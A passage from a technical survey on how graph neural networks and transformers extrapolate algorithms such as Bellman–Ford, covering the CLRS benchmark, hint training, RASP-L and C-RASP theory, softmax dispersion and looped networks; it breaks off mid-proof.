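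The encoder, the decoder and the message and update functions were all linear. The part of the network that predicts distances could therefore compute only linear functions, apart from the maximum, as linear algorithmic alignment requires. Yet its accuracy fell to 76.5% on graphs of 500 nodes and 67.7% on graphs of 1,500. On 100 nodes, the mean squared error of the distances was 0.238, a typical error of about 0.5, while edge weights were only between 0.2 and 1. An error that large can put a detour ahead of the best route. Slightly wrong coefficients, whose errors compound with every step, are a likely cause.

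Even with 88.8% of predecessors correct, only about 30% of ten-edge routes would be right if errors were independent, because each route needs ten correct predecessors.

Accuracy again depended on the training graphs. After training only on random graphs, the network found 94% of predecessors in random graphs of 100 nodes but 63% in trees. After training only on trees, it found 97% in trees but 64% in graphs made of four dense clusters. Training on larger graphs also helped. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, accuracy was 96.3% after training on graphs of 100 nodes and 72.7% after training on graphs of 20.

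### Thirty algorithms

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) extended such tests to 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. The name CLRS comes from the initials of the textbook's authors. The algorithms cover sorting, searching, dynamic programming, graphs, strings and geometry. The benchmark represents every task as a graph. In sorting, for instance, each number is a node, and the answer is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order.

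Networks train on 1,000 examples with 16 nodes each and are tested on examples with 64 nodes. The training data also include the algorithm's intermediate states, called *hints*. Numerical inputs lie between 0 and 1 in both training and testing, and the benchmark excludes tasks with numerical answers. The benchmark therefore tests size extrapolation but hardly any value extrapolation.

The table gives 2022 test scores in per cent (micro-F1, a measure similar to accuracy). The five networks were two GNNs with max aggregation, one GNN with attention, Deep Sets and a memory network.

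| Algorithm | Fully connected GNN with max aggregation | Best of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Bellman–Ford | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Prim (minimum spanning tree) | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Floyd–Warshall (all shortest paths) | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Bubble sort | 5.3 | 73.6 |
| Depth-first search | 6.5 | 13.4 |
| Quickselect | 1.4 | 4.4 |
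| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (string search) | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The best network averaged 52.3% over all 30 algorithms, although the GNN in the table had scored above 90% on nearly all of them when tested on new examples with 16 nodes. Max aggregation again beat a sum, this time on every task, but it was far from sufficient for extrapolation. Even Deep Sets, in which the nodes exchange no messages, scored 50.7% on bubble sort.

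Alignment would predict the strong results on breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, but these tasks were also easy because they take few steps. In most of the benchmark's random graphs, half of all pairs of nodes have an edge between them. Almost any two nodes are at most two edges apart, whether the graph has 16 nodes or 64, so the number of steps hardly grows. Depth-first search visits nodes one at a time, so it needs about four times as many steps on 64 nodes as on 16. In the CLRS paper, Veličković and colleagues observe that the networks tended to do best on tasks with few steps.

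These scores are for networks from 2022, and researchers began improving on them that year. Ibarz and colleagues proposed better ways of training with hints and trained one processor on many algorithms at once. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the step-by-step records into text so researchers can test language models on them.

### A more exact match with dynamic programming

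Choosing the right aggregation is only part of matching an algorithm. Dudzik and Veličković describe the remaining parts with a diagram that covers both a GNN round and a step of a dynamic program. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* defines it as three functions between finite sets, which together form a *polynomial span*:

$$W \xleftarrow{\;i\;} X \xrightarrow{\;p\;} Y \xrightarrow{\;o\;} Z$$

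W contains the places where the current values are stored, and Z the places for the new ones. Y contains the messages, and X the arguments from which the messages are made. For each argument, i gives the place its value comes from and p the message it belongs to. For each message, o gives its destination. One step of computation is then

$$\mathrm{new}(z) = \bigoplus_{y:\,o(y)=z}\;\;\bigotimes_{x:\,p(x)=y} \mathrm{old}(i(x))$$

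where ⊗ combines the arguments of a message and ⊕ combines the messages that arrive at the same place.

In Bellman–Ford, each message has two arguments, a neighbour's distance and the weight of the connecting edge. The operation ⊗ adds them, and ⊕ takes the minimum of the messages. In the second step of the earlier example, node b receives 0 + 5 from s, 2 + 1 from a, ∞ + 3 from t and 5 + 0 from itself, and the minimum is 3. A GNN has the same diagram, but an MLP replaces ⊗.

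Dudzik and Veličković note that many existing GNN designs differ from one another in only one function or set of the diagram. It can also locate a mismatch that the choice of aggregation does not reveal. Floyd–Warshall, for example, finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by checking whether the route from i to j becomes shorter if it passes through k:

$$d(i,j) \leftarrow \min\big(d(i,j),\; d(i,k) + d(k,j)\big)$$

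Each of these messages involves three nodes, and 64 nodes form 262,144 ordered triples. The CLRS networks send messages between pairs of nodes, and there are only 4,096 pairs. Information about the other pairs has to pass through the node vectors, which may partly explain the low score of 28.8%.

The diagram makes the comparison of structures precise, but it describes only one step of the computation. It does not show how many steps a larger input needs or whether training finds the right modules.

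### Equal scores in training, unequal scores outside

The designs that extrapolated best for Xu and colleagues also had lower errors inside the training range, but on the CLRS tasks, accuracy inside the range often doesn't predict accuracy outside it. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared several architectures on finding *articulation points*, nodes whose removal splits a graph. All scored 100% on graphs of the training size, but on larger graphs their scores ranged from 69% to 88%.

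Networks with the same architecture can differ in how well they extrapolate. Three networks were trained separately to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations. All three scored 99.5% on sizes seen in training, but on larger ones some scored about 60% and others about 80%. On another task, accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30% to more than 90% after accuracy on graphs of the training size had almost reached its maximum.

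One cause was the way CLRS numbers nodes. Node i of n gets the number (i − 1)/n, so neighbouring numbers are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in testing. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that had learned depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs and tested it on the first quarter of a 64-node graph. The network failed, although this quarter also has 16 nodes and resembles the training graphs. Its node numbers lie between 0 and 0.25, which is within the training range of 0 to 1, but they are closer together than in training. When the researchers used random numbers in increasing order for about half of the training graphs, the average score on seven tasks that depend on the order rose from 60.5% to 66.2%.

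They also separated size from structure, using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. In one test the graphs grew from 16 to 32 nodes, and each node kept four neighbours. In another the graphs stayed at 32 nodes, but the number of neighbours per node rose from four to eight. The table gives the percentage of correct individual answers and, in brackets, the percentage of graphs with no errors.

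| Algorithm | More nodes | More neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 (97.8) | 100.0 (100.0) |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.6 (87.5) | 99.4 (83.0) |
| Depth-first search | 81.8 (3.7) | 98.9 (81.6) |
| Prim | 95.3 (53.2) | 85.7 (4.5) |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.5 (0.0) | 52.0 (0.0) |

Performance on depth-first search fell mainly because of the extra nodes, and on Prim's algorithm mainly because of the extra neighbours. For Bellman–Ford, the two measures are consistent with rare, independent errors, since 0.9957 to the power of 32 is about 0.87. So the network came close to the algorithm but did not learn it exactly, even with 100,000 training graphs.

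A network that scores high on a benchmark can also fail almost completely on other graphs. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored 98% on the CLRS test of finding *bridges*, which are edges whose removal splits a graph. But almost all bridges in those graphs belonged to chains hanging off a connected block. They built 1,000 pairs of graphs, with two dense communities in each graph. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities, so it was a bridge. In the other, a second edge also joined them, so the first was not a bridge. The network judged the first edge correctly in both graphs for only 7 pairs, or 0.7%, when random guessing would give 25%. This is close to the zero that a network would score if it never recognized such bridges, so the network had probably learned a rule about hanging chains.

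In 2022, Mahdavi and colleagues raised their average from 60.9% to 74.3% with 100 times as many training examples, the random numbering and a second processor that passes messages between edges. The extra examples accounted for more than half of the gain. These averages cover 24 tasks instead of 30 because different sorting algorithms become the same task without hints.

### Whether intermediate steps help

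Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress on the benchmark. They reasoned, plausibly, that a few inputs and outputs may not determine the algorithm. On trees, for instance, breadth-first and depth-first search give the same pointers, so the final answers cannot show which one a network should learn.

The 2019 experiments appeared to support this view. On graphs of 100 nodes, networks trained on every step of Prim's algorithm, which builds a minimum spanning tree one node at a time, predicted 90% of predecessors correctly, compared with 24% for networks trained only on the final tree. For Bellman–Ford, step-by-step training scored 88.8% and training on the final answers scored 78.8%, but the higher-scoring network had also learned breadth-first search. When trained on Bellman–Ford alone, the step-by-step network scored 81.1% on 100 nodes, and on 50 nodes it did worse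 than the network trained on final answers (77.5% against 85.9%). Much of the benefit for Bellman–Ford therefore came from learning two related algorithms together.

Hints lowered average scores on CLRS. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed them, the fully connected GNN's average score rose from 51.0% to 60.0%, and it improved on 22 of the 30 algorithms. The average scores of the other two GNNs they tested each rose by about five points.

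Hints may hurt performance for several reasons. During testing, a CLRS network receives its own predicted hints as inputs to the next step, so one wrong hint can spoil all later ones. Hints can also force a network to follow a slow procedure. For example, insertion sort places one number at a time, but a fully connected GNN could in principle find every number's predecessor (the largest number smaller than it) in a single round. The 2019 theory allowed a network to match any algorithm that gives the right answers, but hints require it to match a particular one.

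Some algorithms also have several correct next steps. *Neural Bipartite Matching* (2020) describes a network for Ford–Fulkerson, an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a path with spare capacity. Training on the paths found by breadth-first or depth-first search proved too difficult, because it penalized the network for choosing a different but equally valid path. CLRS avoids this ambiguity by always choosing the lower-numbered node, but the correct answer then depends on the node numbers, whose spacing changes with the size of the graph.

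### Larger inputs need more steps

Linear algorithmic alignment specifies what each module has to learn, but not how many times the network must apply it. Suppose a three-layer GNN has to predict the distance from a source to a node in the middle of a long chain. The node's surroundings within three edges are the same whether the source is 10 or 20 edges away, so the network will predict the same distance in both cases, however it is trained.

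Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, turn this into a lower limit on the error. Let Y be the correct answer at a randomly chosen node, and let B_k be everything within k edges of it. A network with k rounds has an expected squared error of at least

$$\mathcal{E}(k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid B_k]\big)^2\Big]$$

because the average of Y given B_k is the best possible prediction from that information. Suppose each node of a large cycle holds an independent random number, and the answer at a node is the sum of all the numbers within 10 edges, which is 21 numbers. A network with five rounds has access to 11 of them, so even the best prediction leaves 10/21, or 48%, of the variance unexplained.

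A long computation does not always depend on distant nodes, though. If each step halves the influence of the neighbours and mixes in the node's own input, the effect of distant nodes fades quickly. Stopping after five steps leaves a squared error of at most 0.1% of the inputs' variance, however long the full computation is. Shortest paths have no such damping, because changing one edge's weight can change a distance on the other side of the graph by the same amount.

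### Shared layers, stopping and scale

If all rounds share one module, a network can run for longer on larger graphs, but a person or part of the network must then decide when to stop. The 2019 network of Veličković and colleagues has a small additional module that uses the node vectors and their average to estimate how likely it is that the algorithm has finished. The algorithm supplies the labels for training this module. On graphs of 100 nodes, the module was right about 98% of the time. The CLRS baselines don't need such a module because they receive the correct number of steps, even during testing.

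If the right stopping point is unknown, a network can learn one by averaging the outputs of its steps, weighting each by the probability of stopping there. Suppose the network stops after the first step with probability 0.2, after the second with probability 0.5 if it reaches it, and after the third with probability 0.9 if it reaches that. The three outputs then have weights 0.2, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. These weights change smoothly with the stopping probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities.

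IterGNN, a 2020 design by Tang and colleagues, combines a learned stopping rule with *homogeneous* modules. A function f is homogeneous if

$$f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x) \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

A ReLU MLP without bias terms has this property, and sums, maxima and minima preserve it. If a GNN made of these parts gives the right distances for edge weights from 1 to 5, it also gives the right distances for weights from 100 to 500, as long as it runs for the same number of steps. The finite number that stands for infinity at unreached nodes must also be 100 times larger.

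Homogeneity therefore covers one kind of value extrapolation, a uniform change of scale, but not a graph with weights of both 1 and 500, because that ratio did not occur in training. In 2022, Mahdavi and colleagues described homogeneity as a desirable property and finding sufficient conditions as an open problem.

### Looped GNNs

Running a module more often than in training is useful only if it has learned the right step. Wang and colleagues call a GNN that reuses one processor in this way a *looped GNN*, and they limit its error under an extra assumption. Suppose each correct step shrinks the difference between two states by a factor ρ below 1, and the learned step adds an error of at most ε. Then after K steps the error in the state is at most

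$$e_K \le \rho^K e_0 + \frac{1-\rho^K}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the second term never exceeds 0.1, even after a thousand steps. In the 2019 theorem, errors could double at every module. But Bellman–Ford does not satisfy the assumption that ρ is below 1. If every distance estimate is too high by 1, every new estimate is also too high by 1, so errors can add up from step to step.

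The first experiments used a damped averaging process that does satisfy it. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000. The correct number of steps either stayed the same or grew with the size of the graph. One group of networks was trained to match the correct intermediate result after each step, and the other was trained to match the final answer at every step.

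The best number of steps for the first group grew with the size of the graph and closely followed the correct number in most tasks. For the second group it stayed near the number used in training, and further steps increased the error. Training had rewarded the second group for reaching the final answer within a fixed number of steps, so these networks had not learned an update that remained useful when repeated. When the correct number of steps rose to 50, the best number for the first group levelled off at about 2.5 times the training depth, because each extra step added a small error and brought less and less new information.

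These results support the use of intermediate labels more clearly than the CLRS results do. Each step here has one correct result, which a single round of message passing can compute. Many CLRS hints need more than one round or depend on arbitrary tie-breaking rules, which may be why the two sets of results disagree.

Wang and colleagues also tested *Loop-Freeze-Steer*, a method for adjusting a trained network to larger graphs. It keeps the encoder and processor fixed and trains only the decoder and a small controller, which modifies the node vectors before each step based on the graph's size and the step number. The controller initially changes nothing, so the adjustment starts from the original network.

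Wang and colleagues applied it to chip placement, where a network predicts the position of every cell in a circuit. The original network had learned from designs with at most 500 cells. They adjusted that network on artificial designs with 500 to 1,000 cells and tested it on designs with up to 2,800. In a separate test, they adjusted and tested it on real designs. The table gives the root mean squared error.

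| Network | Trained parameters | Largest artificial designs | Real designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth, fully retrained | 5.85 million | 7.54 | 6.78 |
| Looped, fully retrained | 5.85 million | 5.30 | 6.01 |
| Looped, Loop-Freeze-Steer | 0.17 million | 5.61 | 6.24 |

Looping reduced the error on the largest designs by 25 to 30%, but this is weak evidence about long computations because the looped networks ran their processor only twice. Across all the tests, Loop-Freeze-Steer's error was 4 to 14% higher than that of full retraining of the looped network, but it trained only 2.9% as many parameters. It outperformed full retraining by up to 22% in some of the averaging tasks when the test graphs were at least about ten times larger than those used for the adjustment. This advantage appeared only in networks trained on final answers, and full retraining was more accurate in every setting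 of that comparison when the networks had been trained on every step.

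## 2023–2026: the same question asked of transformers

The networks in the previous sections receive a graph and pass messages along its edges. A *transformer*, the architecture behind large language models, receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits, and keeps a vector for each. Each layer starts with an *attention* step, in which every position computes a score for itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. An MLP then processes each position's vector separately, using the same parameters at every position. Many transformers also add a *position encoding*, a vector that marks a token's place in the sequence.

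A layer therefore resembles one round of a GNN with an edge from every earlier position. But the input has no graph marking the relevant positions, so the model has to pick them out using learned scores, even in sequences longer than any in training. An algorithm aligns with a transformer if each of its steps selects earlier positions by a simple rule, combines their contents and then performs a computation at each position. The number of steps must also be fixed, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

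### A programming language for transformers

In 2021 Weiss and colleagues turned these operations into a programming language, RASP. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) restricts it to RASP-L, which is meant to contain only operations that a transformer can learn and perform at any length. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer.

Counting is a simple example. Given the numbers 2 and 5, the network should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and a stop sign. The program produces one token at a time:

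1. Find the latest start sign and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Read the last token, x. If x is the sign that ends the question, output a. If x equals b, output the stop sign.
3. Otherwise, output x + 1.

Attention can carry out the first instruction because each position either comes right after a start sign or does not. The rest is a calculation at a single position. The program does not depend on how many numbers came before x, so it works for a count of any length.

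RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer cannot add layers for a longer input. A program can compare two positions or move from one to the next, but it cannot do other arithmetic with them, such as halving the last position to find the middle of the input. Halving is excluded because a position encoding that supports it for 20 positions may not support it for 50.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has learned its training lengths almost perfectly is likely to work on longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program for the task must exist, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. Transformers trained to count, for instance, did not extrapolate at all when every training sequence had the same length. This dependence on training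 data resembles the finding that a GNN learned shortest paths from some kinds of training graph and not from others.

They tested the conjecture on transformers trained from scratch. An answer was correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Longest training input | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50 | 100 | nearly perfect |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 40 | 50 | perfect |
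| Most frequent token | 10 | 60 | median accuracy 50% |
| Addition or parity | various | 5 or more longer | no better than chance |
| Addition, digits labelled, answer reversed | over 40 | 50 | perfect in most runs |
| Parity with written steps | 40 | 50 | perfect in all runs |

(Parity means deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even or odd.)

With training lengths of 60 or more, counting was nearly perfect even at length 150. But the start and end numbers ranged from 0 to 155 in training too, so the network had already been trained on each step from x to x + 1. Only the length of the count was new, which makes this size extrapolation without value extrapolation.

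Plain addition has no simple RASP-L program because lining up the digits of two numbers requires arithmetic with positions, and because a carry moves from right to left while the network writes from left to right. Zhou and colleagues removed both obstacles by labelling the digits and reversing the answer. The sum 54 + 37 becomes a5 b4 + a3 b7, and the answer, 91, becomes b1 a9. The result in the table for this format comes from the hardest sums, such as 381 + 619, in which the carry runs through every digit. For parity, the network wrote down the running result at every 1.

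These changes of format are the best evidence for the conjecture, because the architecture stayed the same and only the difficulty of the program changed. The conjecture also correctly predicted that written steps can reduce accuracy on longer inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent token, the researchers designed intermediate steps that look natural to people but need a more complex program, and accuracy fell.

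Another experiment shows that the architecture can strongly influence what a network learns from incomplete data. A transformer had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in the training data. It scored 100% on test inputs in which a 0 could appear only among those five. The shortest program for the task checks every bit for a 0, and a program that ignored the last five would need extra instructions. Zhou and colleagues note that MLPs do not generalize in this way.

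The conjecture is hard to apply strictly, since failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. The conjecture also does not predict how far a network will extrapolate or how varied the training data must be. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts with random weights that mix many computations chaotically.

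### A theorem about an idealized learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the conjecture with a theorem. For each length n, its learner chooses from the set U_n of all transformers that accept inputs up to length n and give the right output on every input up to length n/2. It does not use gradient descent, but picks a transformer T_n that is almost as simple as possible, with complexity R(T_n) at most 1/n above the lower limit for U_n.

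The measure R adds up the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the separate attention steps within a layer), the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention that depends only on the positions of two tokens.

The theorem concerns functions that can be computed by an idealized transformer that accepts inputs of any length but uses positions only in limited ways. It can use repeating patterns, such as whether a position is odd or even, and it can look back a fixed distance. These are exactly the functions for which the complexity R(T_n) stays bounded and, from some length N₀ on, every T_n is correct on all inputs up to length n. In the proof, bounded complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each incorrect one makes an error at some finite length. Once the training inputs include all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

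To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet a condition, and adds, subtracts and compares such counts. For example, it can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts. The theorem covers every function that has a C-RASP program using positions only in the limited ways just described.

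Several tasks are provably outside the theorem's class or have no such program:

- parity
- copying strings with repeated tokens
- adding numbers of n digits
- deciding whether the last token other than e is a b, a simple test of memory

The proof for copying and addition splits the input in half. In a qualifying transformer, the second half can depend on the first only through C log N bits, where C is fixed and N is the length of each half. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10, so C would have to be about 100. For a million bits, it would have to be about 50,000. The idealized learner therefore needs ever more complex transformers as the length grows. The argument does not strictly rule out success at twice the training length.

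Huang and colleagues used gradient descent to train transformers on 17 simple formal languages, with lengths up to 50, and tested them on lengths up to 150. The transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 languages that had a suitable C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably had none. The researchers chose training settings by accuracy at lengths up to 100, so only the results from 101 to 150 are a fair test of extrapolation. The agreement between C-RASP and the results is still impressive, since all 17 languages are easy for older recurrent networks.

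The theorem assumes far more than these experiments provided. There are more than two quadrillion binary strings of length up to 50, and the idealized learner has to match all of them. The theorem also does not give N₀.

Later papers show that N₀ cannot always be calculated. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) derives sufficient training lengths for some C-RASP functions with one or two layers. But in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can take the size of any C-RASP program and return a training length that is always enough, even if the programs have only two layers. For fixed-precision transformers, they prove a bound on this length that grows exponentially and cannot be improved.

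An exponential bound is hard to reconcile with experiments in which a length of 50 was enough. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive theory so far and offers a partial answer. For restricted versions of C-RASP, a polynomial bound is enough if length is measured after compression, such as writing a thousand repetitions of ab as (ab)¹⁰⁰⁰. All these results assume an idealized learner. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes bounds for gradient-based training as a major task for future work.

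### How close this is to algorithmic alignment

Both kinds of theory predict that a network will extrapolate when its architecture supplies the hard parts of an algorithm and only simple parts remain to be learned. For Xu and colleagues, the simple parts must be linear, because ReLU MLPs trained by gradient descent continue in straight lines outside their training range. The transformer theories don't require linearity. Tokens come from a finite set and the variables in RASP-L are bounded integers, so an MLP can in effect learn a table of answers and never receive an unfamiliar number. These theories therefore do not predict what happens when an edge weight rises from 5 to 500.

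Xu and colleagues derive their theorems from the behaviour of gradient descent, but only for very wide, shallow networks. Huang and colleagues' theorem covers transformers with many layers, but instead assumes that the learner is biased towards simple solutions. Their work shares the idea of matching an architecture to an algorithm but does not extend the 2020 theory of extrapolation.

### Why attention blurs a maximum

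One quantity does leave its training range when the input grows, namely the number of terms in attention's weighted average. The usual formula for the weights is the *softmax*:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

where s_i is the score of item i. Suppose one item has a score of 5 and the other n − 1 items have a score of 0. The weight of the first is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 0.94 for 10 items, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. If that item holds the value 10 and the others hold 0, attention outputs 9.4 for 10 items and 1.3 for 1,000. A GNN with max aggregation outputs 10 in both cases, because a true maximum ignores all the smaller values, however many there are.

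Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention spreads out as the input grows in every ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary. Attention scores stay within a fixed range δ at any input length, so with n items, no item's weight can exceed e^δ/n. In Gemma 2B, a small language model, the average range was 5.69 on a text of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that range can give any single token at most about 7% of the weight at that length. The largest range was 14.78, and the limit affects a head with that range only beyond 2.6 million tokens.

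In their main experiment, a network with one attention head was trained on sets of at most 16 items to report a feature of the largest one. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights after training, by an amount that depended on how spread out they were, raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%.

The theories of length generalization avoid this problem by assumption. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights, and Huang and colleagues multiply every score by the logarithm of the input length. In the example above, this scaling changes the top item's weight to n⁵/(n⁵ + n − 1), which stays close to 1. If the scores differ by g, the weight is nᵍ/(nᵍ + n − 1), so the top item keeps most of the weight in long inputs only if g is greater than 1.

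That difference can shrink as the number of items grows. Among 16 random numbers between 0 and 1, the two largest are on average 0.06 apart, but among 16,384 they are only 0.00006 apart. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) found that the scores of trained softmax networks were off by a few thousandths of the range. Errors of that size hardly matter for 16 items, but among thousands they determine which item scores highest, so taking the true maximum of the same scores would also pick the wrong item.

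Mohsenvand's remedy is a layer that compares items directly, counts how many others outrank each one, and picks the item with a count of zero. After training on at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets of every size up to 16,384, in all ten training runs. A version trained with a soft count fell to 42% accuracy at 4,096 items. When the same trained weights used an exact count instead, accuracy was at least 99.96%. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and the soft count had caused the errors.

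A related layer averaged 97.04% on the 30 CLRS algorithms without hints. The strongest earlier model, FloydNet, had scored 96.64%, partly with hints. Both keep a vector for every pair of nodes and update it through a third node, as Floyd–Warshall does. Since FloydNet scored almost as high, this structure probably explains more of the progress since 2022 than exact counting does. However, the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

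In *Tropical Attention*, Hashemi, Teska and Pasque (2025) take an approach closer to aligned GNNs. They replace the softmax with operations from max-plus tropical algebra and report better results than softmax on longer inputs and on larger values.

### Repeating the same layers

Parity is difficult for a transformer partly because the natural method goes through the bits one by one, while the number of layers is fixed. A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer inputs. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, extend RASP-L to looped programs, which may repeat one RASP-L step T(n) times for an input of length n.

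Addition then has a short program. In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01. Adding each column without carrying gives 10, and the carries, moved one place to the left, also give 10. Adding these two in the same way gives 00 with a carry of 100, and a third step gives 100, which is 4. Numbers with n digits need n + 1 steps. This is much closer to the alignment of a GNN with Bellman–Ford, because the architecture supplies the loop and the network has to learn only one step.

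Fan and colleagues trained such networks on fewer than 20 digits, using only final answers. The networks computed parity almost perfectly beyond 40 digits. They also added and copied almost perfectly on inputs ten digits longer than any in training, where ordinary transformers failed. Training required specifying the correct number of steps for every example, information about the algorithm that ordinary training data do not contain.

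Even with a suitable loop, training does not reliably find the right step to repeat. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that on binary addition, some runs extrapolated far beyond the training lengths while others collapsed just beyond them.

A network can also loop too often. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, prove this for a simplified transformer that decides which of N vertices in a graph are connected. It starts from a matrix P that spreads information from each vertex to its neighbours. After t loops its state is

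$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

Each loop triples the distance information has travelled. Every entry of E is 1/N, so E alone would make all vertices look connected. If the learned number γ were exactly 1, more loops would only help. But if K loops are not quite enough for the training graphs, training with K loops makes γ slightly smaller than 1, because shrinking the unfinished part reduces the average error. With γ = 0.999, for example, the part that distinguishes separate groups of vertices keeps 99% of its strength after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight.

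In one experiment, a network trained with three loops on paths of 4 vertices solved paths of 16 vertices with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. Unlike the theorem about the idealized learner, the proof describes what gradient descent learns, but it assumes attention without a softmax, unlimited training data and a fixed total number of vertices.

The looped GNNs that Wang and colleagues trained on final answers also got worse with too many steps. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined the internal workings of looped transformers that apply a chain of operations to a starting state. In one design, each loop applied the next operation to a state stored at a fixed position, and the networks kept doing this correctly beyond the training length of 12. In much longer chains, the internal signals that mark the next operation became unreliable, and the networks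 rarely corrected their errors.

Extra loops are less risky when the algorithm keeps its values bounded. The power method finds the main direction of variation in a dataset by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling it. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that looped transformers can learn this algorithm through training, and its guarantee extends to new data as long as every data vector has length 1. Layer normalization supplies the rescaling step here, although it stops plain ReLU networks from continuing a straight line.

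## 2025–2026: a proof that a trained graph network implements Bellman–Ford

By 2025, researchers could explain why a GNN with min aggregation should extrapolate on shortest paths, but no theorem guaranteed that a trained one would. Several results showed that a GNN can express an algorithm, meaning that some choice of weights makes it compute the right answers, but *Quantifying Mechanistic Gaps in Algorithmic Reasoning via Neural Compilation* (2025) notes that gradient-based training is not guaranteed to find those weights. The 2019 theorem on algorithmic alignment covered learning, but only for test inputs that resemble the training data. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proved that a trained GNN extrapolates, but only for infinitely wide networks computing a graph's maximum degree.

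In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a result for Bellman–Ford itself. If a GNN of any width with min aggregation reaches a low enough loss on a few small graphs, it computes nearly correct shortest-path distances on graphs of every size. The loss includes a penalty on the number of non-zero parameters, which rules out other ways of fitting the training graphs. The paper was posted as a preprint in March 2025 and appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2026.

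### The network

Layer ℓ of the network computes

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\mathrm{up}}^{(\ell)}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\mathrm{agg}}^{(\ell)}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, w_{(u,v)}\big),\; h_v^{(\ell-1)}\Big)$$

As in the earlier GNNs with min aggregation, a module f_agg computes the messages and the network takes their minimum entry by entry. An update module f_up then combines the result with the node's old vector. Both modules are ReLU MLPs with m layers, and every node again has a zero-weight edge to itself.

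The network has L such layers and must carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford. Edge weights are never negative. The source starts with the value 0, and a large number β again stands for infinity. This number must exceed the sum of all edge weights in the graph, so that no real distance can be as large.

### Five parameters and eight graphs

Nerem and colleagues start with a toy model that has one layer and five parameters, here called p, q, r, b and c:

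$$h_v = \sigma\Big(r \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(p\,x_u + q\,w_{(u,v)} + b\big) + c\Big)$$

Here σ(z) = max(0, z), and x_u is the current distance estimate at node u. The model carries out one step of Bellman–Ford if p = q = r = 1 and b = c = 0. It also does so if p = q = 2, r = ½ and b = c = 0, because the conditions are only that rp = 1, rq = 1 and rb + c = 0, along with some restrictions on signs.

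The training set consists of eight paths, each with one or two edges.

| Paths | Edge weights | Values before the step | Correct value at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with one edge | a = 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0, β | a |
| Four with two edges | a = 10, 12, 14 or 16, then 0 | 0, a, β | a |

Suppose the model gives the right answer on all eight. In a one-edge path, the far node receives the message σ(qa + b) from the source and σ(pβ + b) from itself. If the minimum picks the node's own message, the output does not depend on a. It also does not depend on a if the inner ReLU outputs 0. Each of these two cases produces a single fixed output, so each can give the right answer for at most one of the four paths. On at least two paths, the output must therefore be

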